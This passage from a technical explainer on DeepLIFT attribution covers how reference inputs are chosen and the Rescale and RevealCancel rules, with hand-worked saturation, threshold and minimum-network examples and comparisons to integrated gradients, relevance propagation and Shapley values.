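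Chen and colleagues tried this on home-equity loan data with a simulated fraud model, a simulated credit model and a bank model that combined the two. They masked the five highest-scored of the 22 features and found DeepSHAP competitive with the best methods that need access to every model. It was also several orders of magnitude faster. They recommend it mainly for debugging and finding leads, because it doesn't guarantee properties such as implementation invariance (the same scores for any two models that compute the same function).

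Their rule loses information when an intermediate output equals its reference value, because it then sets the output's score per unit of change to zero. For example, if two features' effects on an intermediate credit score cancel out, both features get a score of zero. Inside a network, DeepLIFT avoids this by passing back multipliers instead of scores.

### How much the scores move

*MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, adapts DeepLIFT to VMamba, an image classifier that scans pictures in four directions. Kakati and Puhan explained 1,000 ImageNet photographs against several references, using the Linear rule for the convolutions, and compared the pixel rankings from each reference. They measured agreement with the average-colour reference by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

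| Reference | Average change in the logit | Rank correlation with the average-colour scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 8.94 | 1 |
| Black | 8.93 | 0.11 |
| White | 8.98 | 0.22 |
| Strongly blurred copy | 8.53 | 0.30 |
| One image of random noise | 8.95 | 0.26 |
| Average over four noise images | 8.95 | 0.39 |

The scores added up correctly in every row. The black and average-colour references had nearly the same total, yet their pixel rankings were almost independent of each other. Completeness is therefore no evidence that a reference is sensible.

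Kakati and Puhan also tested which reference best identified the pixels that the classifier depends on. They replaced pixels with the average colour, first from the highest-scored down and then from the lowest-scored up, and measured the gap between the two curves of the model's response. The gap was 2.05 for the average-colour reference, 2.76 for the blurred copy and 2.79 for the four noise images. With a modified rule for the convolutions, the gaps were 3.75, 3.74 and 4.10, so the rule mattered more than the reference in this test.

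Tests that remove pixels must fill them with something, and the choice of filler can favour particular methods. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that, for a linear model, gradient × input and integrated gradients are among the optimal methods when the filler is zero, but other methods are optimal when it is uniform noise. In Kakati and Puhan's test, noise references performed best even though the filler was the average colour, so a bias towards references that match the filler is unlikely to explain the result.

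Integrated gradients also needs a reference, and results on how much the choice matters are mixed. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) scored the method on 500 ImageNet pictures with a pixel-removal measure where higher is better, and got 0.156 with a zero reference, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tried twelve references with its own variant. On one network, one of its measures barely changed (0.591 for zeros, 0.589 for a random colour, 0.591 for the average colour), but on the other, a stability measure rose from 1.07 with zeros to 89.6 with a random colour. Even when a test score is steady, the explanations may not be, since two quite different rankings of the pixels can score equally well.

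For network intrusion detection, *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) compared a zero reference with a real training record that the classifier places near its decision threshold. With the real record, the correlation between scores and the effect of replacing features, averaged over four datasets, rose slightly for DeepLIFT, from 0.51 to 0.54, and fell from 0.57 to 0.43 for integrated gradients, which reversed the order of the two methods. The study also changed how integrated gradients treats discrete features along the path, so the reference may not account for the whole drop.

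### One reference or many

A single reference is best when the user has a definite comparison in mind, such as a blank page. It takes one backward pass, and anyone can look at it to see what the scores mean. A real record used as the reference also satisfies the data's constraints, whereas an all-zero vector in a network-traffic dataset describes a connection that uses no protocol. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) reviews earlier comparisons in which zero references gave unreliable results and references suited to the domain did better.

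Averaging over references can hide effects that a single comparison would show. In the first table, $x_1$ scores 2 against $(1, 1)$ and −2 against $(3, 1)$ because it is above one reference and below the other. The average is 0, as if $x_1$ didn't matter.

The argument for using a distribution of references is that any single reference gives zero contribution to input values that match it, and that there is often no obvious neutral input. *FRInGe* (2026) cites work in particle physics where averaging over background events gave more meaningful scores than a zero reference. The choice of background examples may also matter less than the choice of a single reference. *RelShap* (2026) reports that it has a negligible effect on Shapley-based scores as long as the background data have the same distribution as the training data, but cites earlier work in which skewed or deliberately manipulated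 backgrounds distorted the scores substantially.

Using several references adds a moderate amount of computing time. Kakati and Puhan's method took 2.17 seconds per image with one reference, 8.66 seconds with four in sequence and 3.17 seconds with four in one batch. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of depression detection from brain recordings, used DeepSHAP with 40 random training samples as its background, on the grounds that fewer samples could make the scores unstable and the full training set would take too long.

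The two approaches can be combined by averaging over a sensible comparison group. Chen and colleagues did this with a network that predicts death within fifteen years from health-survey data. When they compared an older man with the general population, his prediction depended heavily on his age and sex. When they compared him with other older men, sex no longer mattered, age mattered less and physical activity mattered much more. To find such groups automatically, they clustered the survey participants by age and sex and used the cluster nearest to the person as the background. These scores did better than general-population scores when the researchers masked features in order of importance. However, they replaced the masked features with the average older man's values, so the test would be expected to favour the new background, which also compares him with older men.

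## The Rescale rule, gradient saturation and jumps at thresholds

Besides the reference, the scores depend on the rule used for nonlinear units. The Rescale rule, the simpler of the two, covers functions with a single input, such as the ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, and gives each unit one multiplier. Shrikumar and colleagues present it as a remedy for two problems with gradients: they vanish where a unit's output is flat (saturation) and jump where a ReLU switches on (a threshold).

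### The average slope of a unit

For a nonlinear unit $y = f(x)$, the Rescale multiplier is

$$m_{\Delta x \Delta y} = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x} = \frac{f(x) - f(x^0)}{x - x^0},$$

where $x^0$ is the value of $x$ on the reference input. On a graph of $f$, this is the slope of the straight line that joins the reference point to the actual point. It is also the average of the derivative $f'$ over the interval between them. If the sum entering a sigmoid goes from 0 on the reference to 10 on the actual input, the output goes from 0.5 to 0.99995 and the multiplier is about 0.05. The derivative at 10 is about 0.000045, less than a thousandth as large.

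The Rescale multiplier of a unit is its average gradient between the reference input and the actual input, so it always lies between 0 and 1 for a ReLU and between 0 and 0.25 for a sigmoid. Rescale therefore never reverses the sign of the credit that passes through these units or amplifies it.

For a ReLU there are four cases, depending on whether the unit's sum $z$ is positive ("on") or negative ("off") in each of the two forward passes:

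| On the reference | On the actual input | Derivative | Rescale multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | 0 |
| on | on | 1 | 1 |
| off | on | 1 | $z/(z - z^0)$ |
| on | off | 0 | $z^0/(z^0 - z)$ |

Rescale differs from the gradient only at units that changed state between the two passes. If no ReLU in a network changes state, each input's score is its gradient times its difference-from-reference. Thresholds cause problems for gradients in the third row, and saturation causes them in the fourth.

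Rescale also applies the same multiplier to the positive and negative parts of $\Delta x$. RevealCancel lets the two multipliers differ, because using the same one makes Rescale give all the credit for $\min(i_1, i_2)$ to the smaller input.

### When a unit's input barely changes

When a unit's input has hardly changed, the Rescale rule uses the ordinary derivative instead of the ratio, because rounding errors make the division unreliable. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so if two sums near 1 differ by a millionth, rounding can change that difference by about 10%.

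Shrikumar and colleagues justify the switch by noting that the ratio approaches the derivative of $f$ at $x^0$ as $x$ approaches $x^0$. In the 2016 preprint, they appeal to L'Hôpital's rule. The substitution loses almost no accuracy. For a sigmoid whose input is a millionth away from its reference, it changes the score by less than $10^{-13}$.

Koenen and Wright describe taking the derivative at the actual input instead of at the reference. For smooth functions this makes no practical difference, since the two points are almost the same. But the ReLU has a kink at zero. If the reference sum is exactly zero, the ratio is 1 when the actual sum is slightly positive and 0 when it is slightly negative, so it has no single limit.

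### Saturation, worked by hand

Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate saturation with a network of two inputs and one ReLU:

$$h = \max(0,\ 1 - i_1 - i_2), \qquad y = 1 - h.$$

For inputs that are zero or positive, the output equals $i_1 + i_2$ until that sum reaches 1, and stays at 1 from then on. At the input $(1, 1)$, the sum inside the ReLU is −1, so the ReLU's derivative is zero. Both inputs therefore have a gradient of zero, and gradient × input gives both a score of zero. Deleting one input at a time also gives both a score of zero, because the output is still 1 when only one of them is set to 0. Yet setting both to zero, which gives the reference $(0, 0)$, lowers the output to 0.

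With the Rescale rule, the calculation starts from the two forward passes:

| Neuron | On the reference $(0,0)$ | On the input $(1,1)$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z = 1 - i_1 - i_2$ | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| $h = \max(0, z)$ | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| $y = 1 - h$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The ReLU's multiplier is $-1/-2 = \tfrac{1}{2}$. The weights on either side of it are both −1, so each input's multiplier is $(-1) \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times (-1) = \tfrac{1}{2}$. Each input changed by 1, so each gets a score of 0.5, and the scores add up to the change of 1 in the output. (In one passage of the paper, Shrikumar and colleagues write that the derivative of $y$ with respect to $h$ is zero here. It is −1, and the gradient vanishes at the ReLU, as they state correctly elsewhere.)

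Raising both inputs together from the reference shows how the methods diverge. The table gives the score of one input when both have the value $t$:

| $t$ | Output | Gradient × input | Drop when one input is deleted | Rescale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.51 | 1 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

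All three methods agree until the output saturates. Then gradient × input drops immediately to zero, the deletion score declines gradually as each input becomes able to replace the other, and the Rescale score stays at half of the total.

The typical case is a ReLU that has switched off, because its output of zero can be informative when the unit is usually on. In an example from the preprint by Shrikumar and colleagues, a ReLU has an activation of 2 on the reference and 0 on the actual input, which lowers the network's output from 0.5 to 0.1. The gradients with respect to the two inputs are zero, but DeepLIFT assigns one third of the −0.4 change to the first input and two thirds to the second. Sigmoid and tanh units have the same problem at both ends of their range. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore expected the method to be especially useful for recurrent networks, which process a sequence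 step by step and commonly use such units.

Rescale gets the right total in these cases, but the way it divides the total between the inputs can be questioned. At the input $(3, 1)$ in the saturation example, the sum inside the ReLU falls by 4 and $h$ falls by 1, so the multiplier is $\tfrac{1}{4}$ and the scores are 0.75 and 0.25. Either input alone would have brought the output to 1, and the Baseline Shapley values are 0.5 each. Rescale divides credit in proportion to how much each input changed the sum, including any change past the point where the output saturates. At $(9, 1)$ the second input would get only 0.1, although it could have produced the entire output alone.

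The fix also depends on the reference. With $(1, 0)$ as the reference for the input $(1, 1)$, the output is 1 in both passes and both scores are zero. These scores are correct for this comparison, because adding $i_2$ doesn't change the output. But if the output is already saturated at the reference, the scores can't show which inputs caused the saturation.

### Thresholds, worked by hand

For the second fault, Shrikumar and colleagues use a single ReLU with a bias of −10:

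$$y = \max(0,\ x - 10).$$

The output is zero until $x$ passes 10, then rises with a slope of 1. With a reference of $x = 0$, the scores are as follows:

| $x$ | Output | Gradient × input | Left over for the bias | Rescale multiplier | Rescale score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.1 | 0.1 | 10.1 | −10 | 0.0099 | 0.1 |
| 11 | 1 | 11 | −10 | 0.091 | 1 |
| 15 | 5 | 15 | −10 | 0.33 | 5 |
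| 20 | 10 | 20 | −10 | 0.5 | 10 |

As $x$ goes from 9.9 to 10.1, the output barely changes, but gradient × input goes from 0 to 10.1. The scores of $x$ and the bias still add up to the output, because the bias gets −10, but a heatmap of the inputs doesn't show the bias. The Rescale score rises from 0 with the output.

With only one input, every method that satisfies summation-to-delta passes this test. But the Rescale multiplier also rises gradually from zero, and this carries over to units with several inputs. For example, for $\max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 10)$ with $x_1 = 6$ and a reference of zeros, gradient × input goes from $(0, 0)$ to $(6, 4.1)$ as $x_2$ goes from 3.9 to 4.1, while Rescale goes from $(0, 0)$ to about $(0.06, 0.04)$.

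Jumps of this kind also appear in trained networks. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to detect short motifs in simulated DNA and compared each motif's score with how closely the letters matched the motif. With gradient × input, the score rose suddenly at a certain quality of match and was then nearly the same for good and excellent matches. Weak matches that arose by chance could therefore score too high. The scores from DeepLIFT and integrated gradients rose more gradually.

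### Where a jump remains

Shrikumar and colleagues claim that using differences from a reference lets DeepLIFT avoid "discontinuities caused by bias terms". This is correct as worded, but the multiplier still jumps at $z = 0$ when the reference sum $z^0$ is exactly zero, as the table of the four ReLU cases shows. When $z^0$ is negative, the multiplier is 0 up to $z = 0$ and then rises continuously as $z/(z - z^0)$. When $z^0$ is positive, the multiplier is 1 down to $z = 0$ and then falls continuously as $z^0/(z^0 - z)$. When $z^0$ is zero, the reference is at the ReLU's kink, so the multiplier is 0 for negative $z$ and 1 for positive $z$.

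A short calculation, which is not from the DeepLIFT paper, shows the effect on the scores. Take

$$y = \max(0,\ i_1 - i_2)$$

with a reference of $(0, 0)$, and hold $i_1$ at 5. At $i_2 = 4.9$ the sum is 0.1 and the multiplier is 1, so the scores are 5 and −4.9. At $i_2 = 5.1$ the sum is −0.1 and the multiplier is 0, so both scores are 0. The output has only moved from 0.1 to 0, but the first input's score has fallen from 5 to 0. Summation-to-delta doesn't prevent this, because it constrains only the total, which goes from 0.1 to 0 just as the output does.

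A bias removes the jump by moving the reference off the kink, but if the bias is small, the score still changes steeply. With a bias of −0.01, the ReLU switches off at $i_2 = 4.99$, and the first input's score falls continuously from 4.5 at $i_2 = 4.9$ to 2.5 at $i_2 = 4.98$ and 0 at $i_2 = 4.99$. With a bias of −1, the ReLU switches off at $i_2 = 4$, and the score at $i_2 = 3.9$ is only 0.45. In general, the multiplier reaches one half when the actual sum is as far above zero as the reference sum is below it, so the multiplier rises more abruptly the closer the reference sum is to zero.

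Changing the reference has the same effect. With the reference $(0, 1)$ and no bias, the unit's reference sum is −1. At $(5, 4.9)$ the scores are about 0.45 and −0.35, and they shrink smoothly to zero as $i_2$ approaches 5. Sigmoid and tanh units don't have this problem with any reference, because their derivatives and average slopes are continuous.

Continuity at each unit makes the scores of the whole network continuous, since the chain rule only multiplies and adds the multipliers, but it doesn't guarantee that the scores are stable. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested stability on 512 ImageNet photographs with DeepLIFT (using the Rescale rule and a reference of the average colour), integrated gradients and the plain gradient. They randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 8 on what is normally a 256-step scale, which is too little for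 a person to notice. The network's predicted class stayed the same, but for all three methods, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels were still among the top 1,000.

That measure is strict, because 1,000 pixels are only about 2% of a typical image, and Ghorbani and colleagues note that random changes left the overall shape of the heatmaps largely intact. Changes designed to alter the explanation did much more damage, and integrated gradients resisted these best. The experiment can't distinguish true jumps from steep but continuous changes. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the network is often the cause, because its slopes change quickly from one input to the next and an accurate explanation has to change with them. If so, using a continuous method removes the jumps that come from the method, but not the changes that come from the network's sensitivity.

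### A backward pass with different slopes

The equivalence that Ancona and colleagues prove, between the Rescale rule and backpropagation with average slopes, also makes it easier to compare Rescale with other methods. They write the derivative of an output $S_c$ with respect to an input $x_i$ as the usual sum over paths, but with a general function $g$ in place of the nonlinear units' slopes:

$$\frac{\partial^g S_c}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{\text{paths}} \Big(\prod w\Big)\Big(\prod g(z)\Big).$$

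Setting $g(z) = f'(z)$ gives the gradient. Setting $g(z)$ to the average slope, $(f(z) - f(z^0))/(z - z^0)$, gives DeepLIFT's multiplier under the Rescale rule. The two calculations differ only at the nonlinear units, because for a weighted sum the multiplier and the derivative both equal the weight.

In pseudocode the whole method is:

```
run the network on the reference input; store z_ref at each nonlinear unit
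run the network on the actual input;    store z     at each nonlinear unit

slope(z, z_ref):
    if |z - z_ref| < tolerance:  return f'(z_ref)
    return (f(z) - f(z_ref)) / (z - z_ref)

set m = 1 at the target, then go backwards:
    weighted sums:    m_i = sum over j of  w_ji * m_j
    nonlinear units:  m_in = slope(z, z_ref) * m_out

score_i = m_i * (x_i - x_ref_i)
```

If `slope` always returned $f'(z)$, the last line would give gradient × difference-from-reference. Ancona and colleagues show that overriding the slopes for a related method takes five lines of TensorFlow code.

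The same form shows that Rescale averages the slope of each unit separately, whereas integrated gradients averages the slope of the whole network at once. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) therefore describes Rescale as a layer-by-layer version of integrated gradients.

### The networks in which Rescale adds nothing

Layer-wise relevance propagation fits into the same formula. Its basic rule passes a unit's relevance back to its inputs in proportion to $w_i x_i / z$, where $z$ is the unit's weighted sum, including the bias. An output unit starts with a relevance equal to its own activation, $f(z)$, so input $i$ receives

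$$f(z)\,\frac{w_i x_i}{z} = \frac{f(z)}{z}\, w_i\, x_i.$$

This is a weight times an input times a slope, with $g(z) = f(z)/z$. Ancona and colleagues show that the same holds through all the layers. (The ε-rule adds a small number ε to the denominator to prevent division by zero, and the result is exact only when ε is negligible.)

The slope $f(z)/z$ is the Rescale slope with both $z^0$ and $f(z^0)$ set to zero. So the two methods agree if every unit's sum and activation are zero on the reference input. Three conditions together are enough for that:

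1. The reference input is all zeros.
2. No layer has a bias, so the sums in the first layer are zero on the reference.
3. Every nonlinear function satisfies $f(0) = 0$, so the first layer's activations are also zero, and so on up through the network.

If the nonlinear functions are also ReLUs, then $f(z)/z$ is 1 for positive $z$ and 0 for negative $z$, which is the ReLU's derivative. Rescale, gradient × input and the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation then give the same scores.

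The conditions are easy to misstate. Koenen and Wright summarise the result as requiring only a zero reference and functions with $f(0) = 0$, but the threshold example meets both requirements, and at $x = 10.1$ gradient × input gives 10.1 and Rescale gives 0.1. The absence of biases is essential. So is the ReLU, for the link with gradient × input. These are the slopes that the three methods use for a unit with a reference sum of 0 and an actual sum of 3:

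| Function | Gradient × input | Relevance propagation | Rescale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh | 0.010 | 0.332 | 0.332 |
| sigmoid | 0.045 | 0.318 | 0.151 |

For the tanh, Rescale still agrees with relevance propagation but not with the gradient. For the sigmoid, all three differ because $f(0) = 0.5$. The slope used by relevance propagation, $f(z)/z$, becomes very large when $z$ is close to zero. At $z = 0.01$ it is about 50, whereas the Rescale slope is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that relevance propagation with the ε-rule failed to produce meaningful scores on networks with sigmoids, and suggested this as the reason.

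Because of this equivalence, Rescale's advantages over gradient × input in a ReLU network come only from biases or a nonzero reference. Both worked examples depend on a bias, which is 1 in the saturation example and −10 in the threshold example. For a single active ReLU with a negative bias $b$ and a zero reference, the Rescale scores are $(s + b)/s$ times the gradient × input scores, where $s$ is the weighted sum of the inputs without the bias. When $s$ is 7, a bias of −3 reduces the scores to 57% of their gradient × input values, but a bias of −0.07 leaves them at 99%.

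It is less clear how often this matters in practice. In the preprint, Shrikumar and colleagues credit non-zero biases for DeepLIFT's better results on images and DNA, but they didn't compare networks with and without biases. In 2017 they reported that integrated gradients did about as well as gradient × input on handwritten digits, and concluded that saturation and threshold problems are uncommon on that task. Ancona and colleagues remark that heatmaps from different gradient-based methods look surprisingly similar on several tasks.

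Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, use the absence of biases to their advantage. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies the output by the same number, so $F(\alpha x) = \alpha F(x)$. The gradient is then the same at every point on the straight line from zero to the input, and its average over the line equals its value at the end:

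$$x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha x)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha = x_i\, \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The left-hand side is the integrated-gradients score with a zero reference, and the right-hand side is gradient × input. So gradient × input satisfies completeness in these networks, and by the previous argument so does every method equivalent to it. Rescale is also implementation invariant in these networks, because its scores equal gradient × input, which depends only on the function the network computes. This removes one of the main objections to DeepLIFT, but only in networks where a single ordinary gradient is enough to compute the same scores.

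Hesse and colleagues propose removing the biases from a network before training, so that one backward pass gives the integrated-gradients scores. They report that this reduced accuracy surprisingly little in the two application areas they tried. Removing the biases doesn't make the scores continuous, though, since the unit $\max(0,\ i_1 - i_2)$ has no bias and its scores still jump from $(5, -4.9)$ to $(0, 0)$. In such networks, the Rescale rule's remaining jump is the jump of gradient × input.

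## The RevealCancel rule for positive and negative contributions

The Rescale rule divides a unit's change in output among its inputs in proportion to how much each input changed the sum. This can mislead when some inputs raise the sum and others lower it, because inputs that cancel out may all have mattered. Shrikumar and colleagues designed the RevealCancel rule, which uses two multipliers per unit, for this case.

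### A minimum credited to one input

Their test case is a small network that computes the smaller of two numbers, $\min(i_1, i_2)$, with a single ReLU:

$$h_1 = i_1 - i_2, \qquad h_2 = \max(0, h_1), \qquad o = i_1 - h_2.$$

If $i_1$ is the larger input, $h_2$ is the excess of $i_1$ over $i_2$, and subtracting it leaves $i_2$. If $i_2$ is the larger, $h_2$ is zero and the output is $i_1$. With a reference of zeros, the input $(3, 1)$ gives these values:

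| Neuron | On the reference $(0,0)$ | On the input $(3,1)$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1 = i_1 - i_2$ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| $h_2 = \max(0, h_1)$ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| $o = i_1 - h_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Under the Rescale rule, the ReLU's multiplier is $2/2 = 1$. The first input affects the output directly, with a multiplier of 1, and through $h_2$, with a multiplier of $1 \times 1 \times (-1) = -1$, so its total multiplier is 0. The second input affects the output only through $h_2$, with a multiplier of $(-1) \times 1 \times (-1) = 1$. The scores are 0 for $i_1$ and 1 for $i_2$.

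These scores add up to the change in the output, but the output needed both inputs, since setting either one to 0 lowers it from 1 to 0. The Baseline Shapley values give each input 0.5. Neither input raises the output alone, so whichever is added second contributes the whole 1, and each input comes second in one of the two orders.

Shrikumar and colleagues trace the error to the score of −1 that $i_2$ receives for $h_2$. If $i_1$ were 0, the ReLU would be off whatever the value of $i_2$, and $i_2$ would contribute nothing to $h_2$. So $i_2$ affects $h_2$ only by cancelling $i_1$, and the Rescale rule does not account for this dependency. Rescale makes the same error in the other direction, giving all the credit to $i_1$ at $(1, 3)$. Gradient × input also gives all the credit to the smaller input, since the gradient of a minimum is 1 for the smaller input and 0 for the larger. Integrated gradients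 with a reference of zeros does the same, because the smaller input stays smaller along the whole line from zero.

### Positive and negative parts

RevealCancel splits each neuron's difference-from-reference into a positive part and a negative part:

$$\Delta x = \Delta x^+ + \Delta x^-.$$

A neuron's contribution score is the sum of the scores of its two parts. For an input to the network, which simply rose or fell, one part is the whole change and the other is zero. For a weighted sum $y = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, the Linear rule sorts the terms $w_i \Delta x_i$ by sign:

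$$\Delta y^+ = \sum_{i:\ w_i \Delta x_i > 0} w_i \Delta x_i, \qquad \Delta y^- = \sum_{i:\ w_i \Delta x_i < 0} w_i \Delta x_i.$$

In the example, $i_1$ raises $h_1$ by 3 and $i_2$ lowers it by 1, so $\Delta h_1^+ = 3$ and $\Delta h_1^- = -1$.

Since $x_i$ has two parts and $y$ has two parts, the Linear rule now needs four multipliers for each connection:

| | From $\Delta x_i^+$ or $\Delta x_i^-$ to $\Delta y^+$ | From $\Delta x_i^+$ or $\Delta x_i^-$ to $\Delta y^-$ |
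|---|---|---|
| $w_i \Delta x_i > 0$ | $w_i$ | 0 |
| $w_i \Delta x_i < 0$ | 0 | $w_i$ |
| $\Delta x_i = 0$ | $\tfrac{1}{2} w_i$ | $\tfrac{1}{2} w_i$ |

Both parts of a neuron's change go into the same group, positive or negative, depending on the sign of the neuron's net effect on the next sum. For example, a hidden neuron with parts 2.5 and −0.5 and a weight of 1 adds 2 to the sum's positive part and nothing to its negative part. The positive part of a sum is therefore the total contribution of the inputs with a net positive effect, after any cancellation within each input.

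The last line of the table covers a neuron whose positive and negative parts cancel, such as 0.5 and −0.5, so its total change is 0. Giving half the weight to each side makes the parts contribute $\tfrac{1}{2} w_i (0.5 - 0.5) = 0$ to both $\Delta y^+$ and $\Delta y^-$, which satisfies summation-to-delta and keeps the multipliers non-zero. A multiplier of 0 would also satisfy summation-to-delta, but it would block all credit to whatever caused the two parts.

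### The rule for nonlinear units

For a nonlinear unit $y = f(x)$, RevealCancel measures the effect of each part of $\Delta x$ on the output, once without the other part and once with it, and takes the average:

$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^- + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0 + \Delta x^-)\big],$$

$$\Delta y^- = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^-) - f(x^0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^+ + \Delta x^-) - f(x^0 + \Delta x^+)\big].$$

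The multipliers are then

$$m_{\Delta x^+ \Delta y^+} = \frac{\Delta y^+}{\Delta x^+}, \qquad m_{\Delta x^- \Delta y^-} = \frac{\Delta y^-}{\Delta x^-}.$$

These are the Shapley values of a game with two players, the positive part and the negative part. The value of a set of players is the unit's output when only those parts are added to the reference sum. Two players can join in only two orders, and the two brackets in each formula are the player's effect when it joins first and when it joins second. Adding the two formulas cancels the intermediate terms and leaves $f(x) - f(x^0)$, so summation-to-delta holds.

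For the ReLU in the minimum network at $(3, 1)$, the four values are

| Parts added to the reference sum of 0 | Sum | Output of the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| positive part only | 3 | 3 |
| negative part only | −1 | 0 |
| both | 2 | 2 |

The positive part contributes 3 if added first and $2 - 0 = 2$ if added second, so the average is $\Delta h_2^+ = 2.5$. The negative part contributes 0 if added first and $2 - 3 = -1$ if added second, so the average is $\Delta h_2^- = -0.5$. Dividing each average by the corresponding change in the sum gives multipliers of $2.5/3 = \tfrac{5}{6}$ for the positive part and $-0.5/-1 = \tfrac{1}{2}$ for the negative part.

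The chain rule gives the remaining multipliers. The weight from $h_2$ to the output is −1, so the positive part of $h_1$ gets a multiplier of $-\tfrac{5}{6}$ and the negative part gets $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. The first input belongs to the positive part and also connects directly to the output with a weight of 1, so its multiplier is $1 - \tfrac{5}{6} = \tfrac{1}{6}$. The second input belongs to the negative part and has a weight of −1, so its multiplier is $(-1) \times (-\tfrac{1}{2}) = \tfrac{1}{2}$. Multiplying by the input changes of 3 and 1 gives both inputs a score of 0.5, the same as their Shapley values. For any two positive inputs, the rule gives each half of the minimum.

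If all contributions to a unit have the same sign, either the positive or the negative part is zero, and RevealCancel reduces to Rescale. The two rules therefore give the same scores in the saturation and threshold examples, where this condition holds.

*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* groups RevealCancel with the αβ-rule, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation that also separates positive from negative terms. The αβ-rule assigns α times the total to the positive terms and −β times the total to the negative terms, where α and β are fixed and $\alpha - \beta = 1$. RevealCancel instead computes the split from the unit's own function. For the ReLU above, it splits a total of 2 into 2.5 and −0.5, which corresponds to $\alpha = 1.25$ and $\beta = 0.25$. When the positive and negative contributions cancel completely, the total is zero, so no fixed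 α can recover them.

### Carrying two multipliers backwards

In the backward pass every neuron has two multipliers with respect to the target $t$, one for each part. The chain rule adds up the routes through both parts of each neuron in the next layer:

$$m_{\Delta x^+ \Delta t} = \sum_j \Big( m_{\Delta x^+ \Delta y_j^+}\, m_{\Delta y_j^+ \Delta t} + m_{\Delta x^+ \Delta y_j^-}\, m_{\Delta y_j^- \Delta t} \Big),$$

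and likewise for $\Delta x^-$. The target starts with a multiplier of 1 for both parts. The earlier proof that the scores add up still applies if one counts each neuron as two.

The bookkeeping is lighter than it looks. According to the table of four multipliers, both parts of a neuron that feeds weighted sums always get the same multiplier. So where weighted sums and nonlinear units alternate, only the sums need two different numbers. In pseudocode:

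```
at a nonlinear unit with reference sum z0 and parts P, N of its change:
    dy_pos = ( f(z0+P) - f(z0) + f(z0+N+P) - f(z0+N) ) / 2
    dy_neg = ( f(z0+N) - f(z0) + f(z0+P+N) - f(z0+P) ) / 2
    m_pos  = m_out * dy_pos / P
    m_neg  = m_out * dy_neg / N

at a neuron i that feeds weighted sums j:
    m_i = sum over j of w_ji * ( m_pos_j             if w_ji * dx_i > 0
                                 m_neg_j             if w_ji * dx_i < 0
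                                 average of the two  if dx_i = 0 )
```

RevealCancel takes little extra computation, because the forward passes already give two of the four values of $f$. But unlike Rescale, it isn't equivalent to an ordinary gradient with different slopes. The multiplier that a sum passes back depends on which inputs raised the sum and which lowered it, so the software also has to change the backward step for weighted sums.

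The minimum network at $(1, 3)$ shows why the half-weight convention matters. The sum $h_1$ now has a positive part of 1 and a negative part of −3. The ReLU's output is 1 with the positive part alone, and 0 with the negative part alone or with both. So $\Delta h_2^+ = 0.5$ and $\Delta h_2^- = -0.5$, and $h_2$ doesn't change overall. A multiplier of 0 from $h_2$ to the output would give $i_1$ only its direct score of 1 and $i_2$ a score of 0, as under Rescale. The half-weights instead give $h_2$ a multiplier of $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ through each part of the output, or −1 in total. The positive and negative parts of $h_1$ then have multipliers of $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ and $-\tfrac{1}{6}$. So $i_1$ scores $1 \times (1 - \tfrac{1}{2}) = 0.5$ and $i_2$ scores $3 \times (-1) \times (-\tfrac{1}{6}) = 0.5$.

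### How close the scores come to Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee had already interpreted the Rescale rule as a fast approximation of the Shapley values, so Shrikumar and colleagues call RevealCancel "an improved approximation" of them. In this interpretation, the values being approximated are the Baseline Shapley values, with the reference input as the baseline.

The rules differ in the number of players in the Shapley game at each unit. Rescale has one player, the whole change in the sum, and the inputs share its effect in proportion to their terms. RevealCancel has two players and needs four values of $f$. The exact Shapley calculation makes every input a player and needs $2^n$ values of $f$ for $n$ inputs. Rescale gives the exact Shapley values when $f$ is a straight line over every sum that a mixture of actual and reference values can produce. The more $f$ bends within that range, the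 worse the estimate can be.

The first row of the following table is the example from the DeepLIFT paper. The other rows are small functions worked out by hand with the same rules. The reference is always zero.

| Function | Input | Rescale | RevealCancel | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $i_1 - \max(0,\ i_1 - i_2)$ | $(3, 1)$ | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| $2\max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1) - \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2)$ | $(2, 1)$ | 0.67, 2.33 | 1.17, 1.83 | 1.5, 1.5 |
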